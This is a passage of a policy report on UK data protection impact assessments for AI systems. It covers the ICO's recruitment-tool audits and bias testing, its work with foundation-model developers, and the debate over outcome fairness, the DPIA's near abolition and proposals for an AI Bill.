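Bias was one of the risks the companies consistently assessed, but the same audits found that their testing for it was often weak. Several companies guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to check for bias. They generally could not show that the guesses were accurate enough, and very few had adequately assessed the risk that their tests would miss real bias. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics.

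Many of the companies also used the "four fifths rule", which requires a tool to select people from every group at no less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule can be misleading even when the data is good. In its second trial, the invented hiring tool described earlier shortlisted 38.3% of all the men and 27.5% of all the women. The ratio is 72%, so the tool would fail, although it shortlisted 85% of qualified men and 80% of qualified women. An employer would learn little about either problem from a DPIA that recorded only a "pass" or "fail".

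The ICO made 296 recommendations across all areas of the audits. The companies accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the rest. The ICO later followed up with the companies that had significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had begun work on the changes. One participant said the audit "definitely prompted us to consider our DPIAs". The results may make the industry look better than it is, because the audits were voluntary and a company that expects to do badly has good reason to refuse one.

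### Employers and model developers

Employers that use such tools have their own duties. For *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers also took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation. The ICO found that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions, and that they had fewer safeguards than those decisions require.

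The executive summary doesn't mention DPIAs, but an employer that mistakes automated decisions for human ones will probably leave the required safeguards out of its DPIA. The law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* also describes "critical deficiencies" in how organisations conducted risk assessments. Sixteen companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations by the time of publication, according to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026).

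In October 2026, the ICO reported on the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other AI tools. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents*, writes that the ICO chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. Ten of them, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had made or promised changes. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into xAI's chatbot, Grok. That investigation was still under way in October.

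The changes include "tougher assessments of safeguards" (DIGIT, *ICO secures better data protection from AI developers*, 2026), which may or may not mean better DPIAs. The ICO expects developers to show that they have safeguards to "materially reduce risk" (Poireault, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, 2026). If the ICO asks for evidence that the safeguards work, that would be a harder test than the one Snap passed. But some of the changes are still only promises, and the ICO accepts that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law. A developer could therefore write a thorough DPIA and still have problems it doesn't know how to fix.

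### How much checking is enough?

Since DPIAs can stay private, the ICO depends partly on complaints to learn where to look. In June 2026, critics accused it of "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints and threatened legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). They compared its new system for sorting complaints to a "digital bin". The dispute covers data protection complaints in general and doesn't show how many involved AI or a poor DPIA. But a rejected job applicant can rarely see the employer's DPIA, and the ICO may never see it either if it doesn't pursue her complaint.

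The ICO generally holds that it should act in proportion to the problem. It explains in *Objective 2*, an account of its work in 2025/26, that it first assesses whether a planned approach is proportionate and "not unduly burdensome" for the organisations it regulates. It published such an assessment of its approach to complaints. In its October statement on AI developers, which Poireault quotes, it promised to intervene where organisations "expose people to avoidable harm or proceed without adequate safeguards".

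This approach has some merit. The recruitment companies agreed to nearly everything the ICO asked of them, and Snap rewrote its DPIA within weeks of a formal threat. But the ICO was already dealing with these organisations. Others have less reason to worry, given that neither Snap nor Chelmer Valley was fined. The maximum fine of £8.7 million will not deter many companies if they expect a chance to correct their DPIA first.

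It is also unclear how much a better DPIA helps the people it is supposed to protect. The ICO judged the quality of Snap's document and counted the recommendations that recruitment companies accepted. It did not measure whether My AI harmed fewer teenagers afterwards, or whether the recruitment tools rejected fewer qualified candidates. Comparing wrongful rejections before and after a company improves its assessment would test this for recruitment, but the company would need more reliable data on candidates' gender and ethnicity than many of the audited firms had.

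## Does this stretch data protection law past its remit?

A hiring tool can wrongly reject a qualified woman while keeping her data accurate, secure and private. She loses a chance at a job, and the Equality Act 2010 already prohibits sex discrimination in recruitment. It is therefore fair to ask why a data protection regulator should be concerned with the rejection. The UK government's *Data: a new direction* (2021), a consultation on reforming the UK GDPR, expresses this doubt throughout and also proposes abolishing the DPIA.

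### The objection to outcome fairness

The consultation distinguishes between three ideas of fairness. Fair data use means using data as people would expect and being open about it. Procedural fairness means following a proper process when making a decision and letting people challenge it. Outcome fairness concerns results, such as whether different demographic groups do equally well. The government accepted that data protection law deals with fair data use and parts of procedural fairness. But it worried that the law "could allow a very broad interpretation" that included outcomes, and thought other laws and regulators might be better suited to judging them.

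One reason was that the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law, might each apply their own concept of fairness to the same system, leaving a company unsure which one to satisfy. This could be worse than ordinary duplication because, as the government pointed out, many definitions of a fair outcome are incompatible. In the invented hiring trial, 200 of the 600 men and 100 of the 400 women are qualified. A perfect tool would shortlist all the qualified applicants and no one else, but that would be 33.3% of the men and only 25% of the women, so it would fail the four-fifths rule. Someone has to decide which measure counts, and the UK GDPR contains no rule for doing so.

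The choice also requires knowledge of the sector. Whether a lender's credit scores are unfair depends partly on how well they predict missed payments, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is presumably better equipped to judge that than the ICO.

Finally, whether an AI system uses personal data is a poor indicator of whether it does harm. The government noted that many AI systems use none. For example, a council could rank its roads for repair with an AI system that relies only on sensor readings, and consistently neglect its poorer districts without ever needing a DPIA.

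The public response was inconclusive. According to the UK government's response to *Data: a new direction* (2022), the consultation received 2,924 responses in total. About a third of those who answered the relevant question agreed that developing a "substantive concept of outcome fairness" in data protection law would pose risks. The government didn't say how many respondents answered that question or what share disagreed, and it warned that such figures do not represent all respondents or the public. Its account of the disagreement is also confusing, because the reason it reports for disagreeing, that data protection law can't cover every use of AI, sounds more like a reason to agree. Many respondents wanted the ICO to help assess outcomes alongside regulators such as the FCA, but there was no consensus on whether data protection law was the right place to deal with AI fairness.

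### What the legal text supports

The wording of the law partly answers the objection. Under Article 1, the UK GDPR protects people's fundamental rights and freedoms, "in particular" their right to the protection of personal data, which implies that it protects other rights too. Article 35(7) requires an assessment of risks to "rights and freedoms". Recital 75, in the explanatory text before the articles, lists discrimination first among the harms that processing may cause. Recital 71 warns against profiling with discriminatory effects, and the government cited it as a source of outcome fairness. An organisation that left discrimination out of its DPIA would struggle to reconcile the omission with these passages.

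But recitals help courts interpret a law without creating duties of their own. The grounds of discrimination in Recital 71 include trade union membership, which the Equality Act does not cover, but not sex or age, so that recital alone would not help the women in the hiring trial.

The 2023 amendment that the ICO cited in the Snap case is also less helpful than it looks, because it defines fundamental rights by reference to the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention's ban on discrimination, in Article 14, applies only in conjunction with another Convention right, such as respect for private life, whereas the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a free-standing ban. If the Convention definition governs Article 35 of the UK GDPR, a company could argue that some unequal outcomes fall outside it.

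In its fairness chapter, the ICO reads data protection law broadly, as protecting people's rights and freedoms, including the right to non-discrimination, and "not just their information rights". It also extends the DPIA to cover potential harm to "society at large". This extension goes beyond the wording of Article 35, which refers only to natural persons, and has the least textual support of any part of the ICO's reading.

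The government had also argued that fairness in data protection originally meant something close to transparency. In its *Response to DCMS consultation "Data: a new direction"* (2021), the ICO accepted that transparency had been the historic focus, but replied that telling people what you are doing with their data does not make it fair. It said it would be "deeply concerned" about any change that meant fairness, including fair outcomes, was no longer central. On overlap with other regulators, it agreed that fairness in data protection should not "operate in a vacuum", and asked for a formal role in cooperating with them. Its model was the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose members at the time were the ICO, the CMA, the FCA and the communications regulator Ofcom. The EHRC, which has the most obvious claim to expertise on discrimination, was not a member.

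### Considering discrimination and ruling on it

The ICO can avoid much of the overlap by requiring organisations to consider discrimination and leaving others to rule on it. In the hiring example, the ICO can ask whether the employer compared rejection rates for qualified men and women, what it found and what it did about the gap. The ICO can leave an employment tribunal to decide whether the remaining gap of five percentage points is unlawful under the Equality Act, which lets an employer justify some indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

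The duty to consider discrimination also doesn't duplicate much existing law. Private companies have no general equivalent of the public sector equality duty, on which the court decided the bias question in *Bridges*. A rejected applicant can bring a claim, but only if she finds out that the tool may have treated women worse. The best argument for the ICO's approach is probably that the DPIA may be the only compulsory assessment that covers discrimination before a private employer starts using a tool.

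Doubts about the ICO's expertise also matter less here, because spotting weak bias tests, as the ICO did in its recruitment audits, takes statistical skill more than knowledge of equality law.

The case for letting the ICO rule on outcomes is weaker. The ICO says unjust discrimination violates the fairness principle, which would mean it could bring the higher tier of fines. But the UK GDPR has no test for which discrimination is unjust. The ICO refers organisations to the EHRC about their Equality Act duties, and expects to work with other regulators when it assesses whether outcomes are fair.

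The ICO has also been cautious in practice. The UK government observed in 2021 that the ICO had taken enforcement action only over fair data use and procedural fairness. The ICO made no ruling on discriminatory outcomes in the later Snap and Chelmer Valley cases, so none of these cases involved the full power it claims.

The ICO can't always avoid judging outcomes, though. If an employer consults it because a tool may reject too many qualified women, the ICO can hardly advise on that risk without deciding whether the outcome would be fair. The EHRC would be a better judge of that, but Article 36 gives it no role.

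### The failed attempt to abolish the DPIA

In 2021 the government planned to replace the DPIA with a "privacy management programme", which each organisation would have designed to suit the amount and sensitivity of the data it handled. The government argued mainly that this would give organisations more flexibility, since some had other ways to identify and reduce risks.

The plan would also have narrowed what organisations had to assess. The programme would have had to include tools for dealing with "privacy risks", a much smaller category than risks to rights and freedoms. An employer might have met that requirement without testing its hiring tool for bias. The government admitted that more high-risk processing might begin without an adequate assessment, but expected the programme's other requirements to make up for this.

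It also wanted to make prior consultation voluntary, arguing that organisations seldom used it and might fear it would lead straight to enforcement. The ICO thought the low use showed that the duty was no great burden. One in four consultations had ended in a warning about the planned processing, and none of the warned organisations had abandoned their plans. The ICO said its involvement had led them to add protections. These are the ICO's own figures and it gave no totals, but they suggest that consultation sometimes changed a project without stopping it.

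The ICO accepted that DPIAs could take more flexible forms, as long as their quality didn't fall, and suggested changing the threshold for prior consultation instead of removing the duty to consult. It also said DPIAs had helped it quickly understand projects during the pandemic, such as contact-tracing apps and a tool that estimated people's risk of dying from COVID-19.

Most respondents on this point opposed removing the DPIA requirement, although some complained that it duplicated wider risk assessments they already did. The UK government decided to remove it anyway. It also decided to make consulting the ICO voluntary, after most respondents agreed that organisations would probably still come forward if the ICO later counted this in their favour. But by then the government was describing compliance with Article 36 as "low", and it isn't obvious why organisations that failed to consult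 the ICO when they had to would do so voluntarily.

The government did not plan to legislate on outcome fairness, and left the question to a white paper on AI. It did plan a new legal condition that would let organisations use sensitive data to monitor and correct bias in AI systems, an idea the ICO had supported. So the government was willing to use data protection law to make bias testing easier, though it doubted that this law should determine what a fair outcome was.

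The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, introduced in July 2022, contained a milder version of the plan. It would have replaced the DPIA with a shorter assessment of high-risk processing and made prior consultation with the ICO optional. The bill fell when Parliament was dissolved for the 2024 general election. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revived many of its other reforms, including the looser rules on automated decisions, but kept the duties to carry out a DPIA and to consult the ICO.

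### The complaint that the law reaches too little

Other critics think data protection law leaves too much AI uncovered. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, received more than 70 pieces of written evidence and held ten evidence sessions on the subject. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It also concluded that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the often less powerful and less well-resourced organisations that deploy their systems.

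The DPIA duty falls on the controller, so an employer that rents a hiring tool has to assess a model it may not be able to inspect or change. The supplier can more easily find and fix a fault, but has no DPIA duty of its own when it acts only as a processor.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI Bill and a single independent regulator for AI. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it proposes due diligence duties for everyone in the supply chain, graded by role and the seriousness of the risk. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), the Committee suggests the EU's AI Act as "a useful point of departure" for these duties.

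Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would also need prior approval. This would be a much stronger check than prior consultation, because an employer could not use a high-risk system until it was approved.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights would keep AI under data protection law. It wants stronger UK GDPR rules on automated decisions, and rejects the idea that human involvement is meaningful merely because a human is present. Its chapter on the problems with existing protections covers resources and technical expertise across regulators, not only at the ICO. A new AI regulator might bring more of that expertise together, but it would also be one more body with a view on fairness, so Parliament would have to decide which body has the final say on discrimination.

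The government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed "with no commitments". The campaign group and other organisations then wrote to the Prime Minister to complain.

### One assessment or several?

Some critics want new assessments for AI. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* recommends compulsory bias assessments for high-risk systems and a reversed burden of proof to help victims of algorithmic discrimination get redress. Open Rights Group's *AI and the UK Public Sector* (2026) proposes procedural reforms including impact assessments before deployment, sunset clauses and authorisation for each use. Respondents to the 2021 consultation had already suggested that organisations should carry out and publish algorithmic impact assessments,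 and the ICO had said these could improve transparency and accountability.

Three kinds of assessment could apply to the same system:

| | DPIA | Equality impact assessment | Algorithmic impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Any controller whose processing is likely to be high-risk | Mainly public bodies, to show that they have considered their equality duty | Any organisation that chooses to; the UK has no general duty |
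| What it covers | Risks to people's rights and freedoms from the use of personal data | Effects on groups that equality law protects | Effects of the system in general, with or without personal data |

The ICO lets organisations combine a DPIA with either of the others, as long as the result contains everything Article 35(7) requires. Combining them makes sense for the hiring tool, because each assessment needs the same description of the system and the same error rates, and the employer should not have to run its trial twice. Separate documents might also contradict each other, for instance if the data protection team rated the risk to women as medium and the equality team rated it as high.

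Merging the documents wouldn't cover the council's road repair system, however, because it uses no personal data and so has no DPIA to add to. Nor would it require a supplier that is only a processor to assess its own model. Closing those gaps would require a new legal duty, but not necessarily a second document. Parliament could require an algorithmic impact assessment and let organisations use it as their DPIA where personal data is involved. Article 35 already allows something similar for processing based on a legal obligation or public task.

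The UK government has since reopened the question of fairness in *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies* (2026), a call for evidence published on 15 July. It asks how appropriate the fairness and accuracy principles are for these technologies and whether they will remain so. This is a more open question than in 2021, when the government asked only how far people agreed that outcome fairness posed risks.

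The government also wants to know how organisations approach DPIAs and impact assessments for equality, human rights and AI, and how far their methods improve fairness in practice. Good answers to the second question would help fill a gap left by the ICO's own checks.

The call could lead to anything from more guidance to "more fundamental reform", and it gives reasons for either. The government wants the UK to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country and is concerned that legal uncertainty may discourage companies, but it also describes meaningful protections as essential to public trust. A new Prime Minister took office soon after the call opened. The call closed on 9 September, five days before the Joint Committee published its report, so respondents could not comment on the Committee's proposals.
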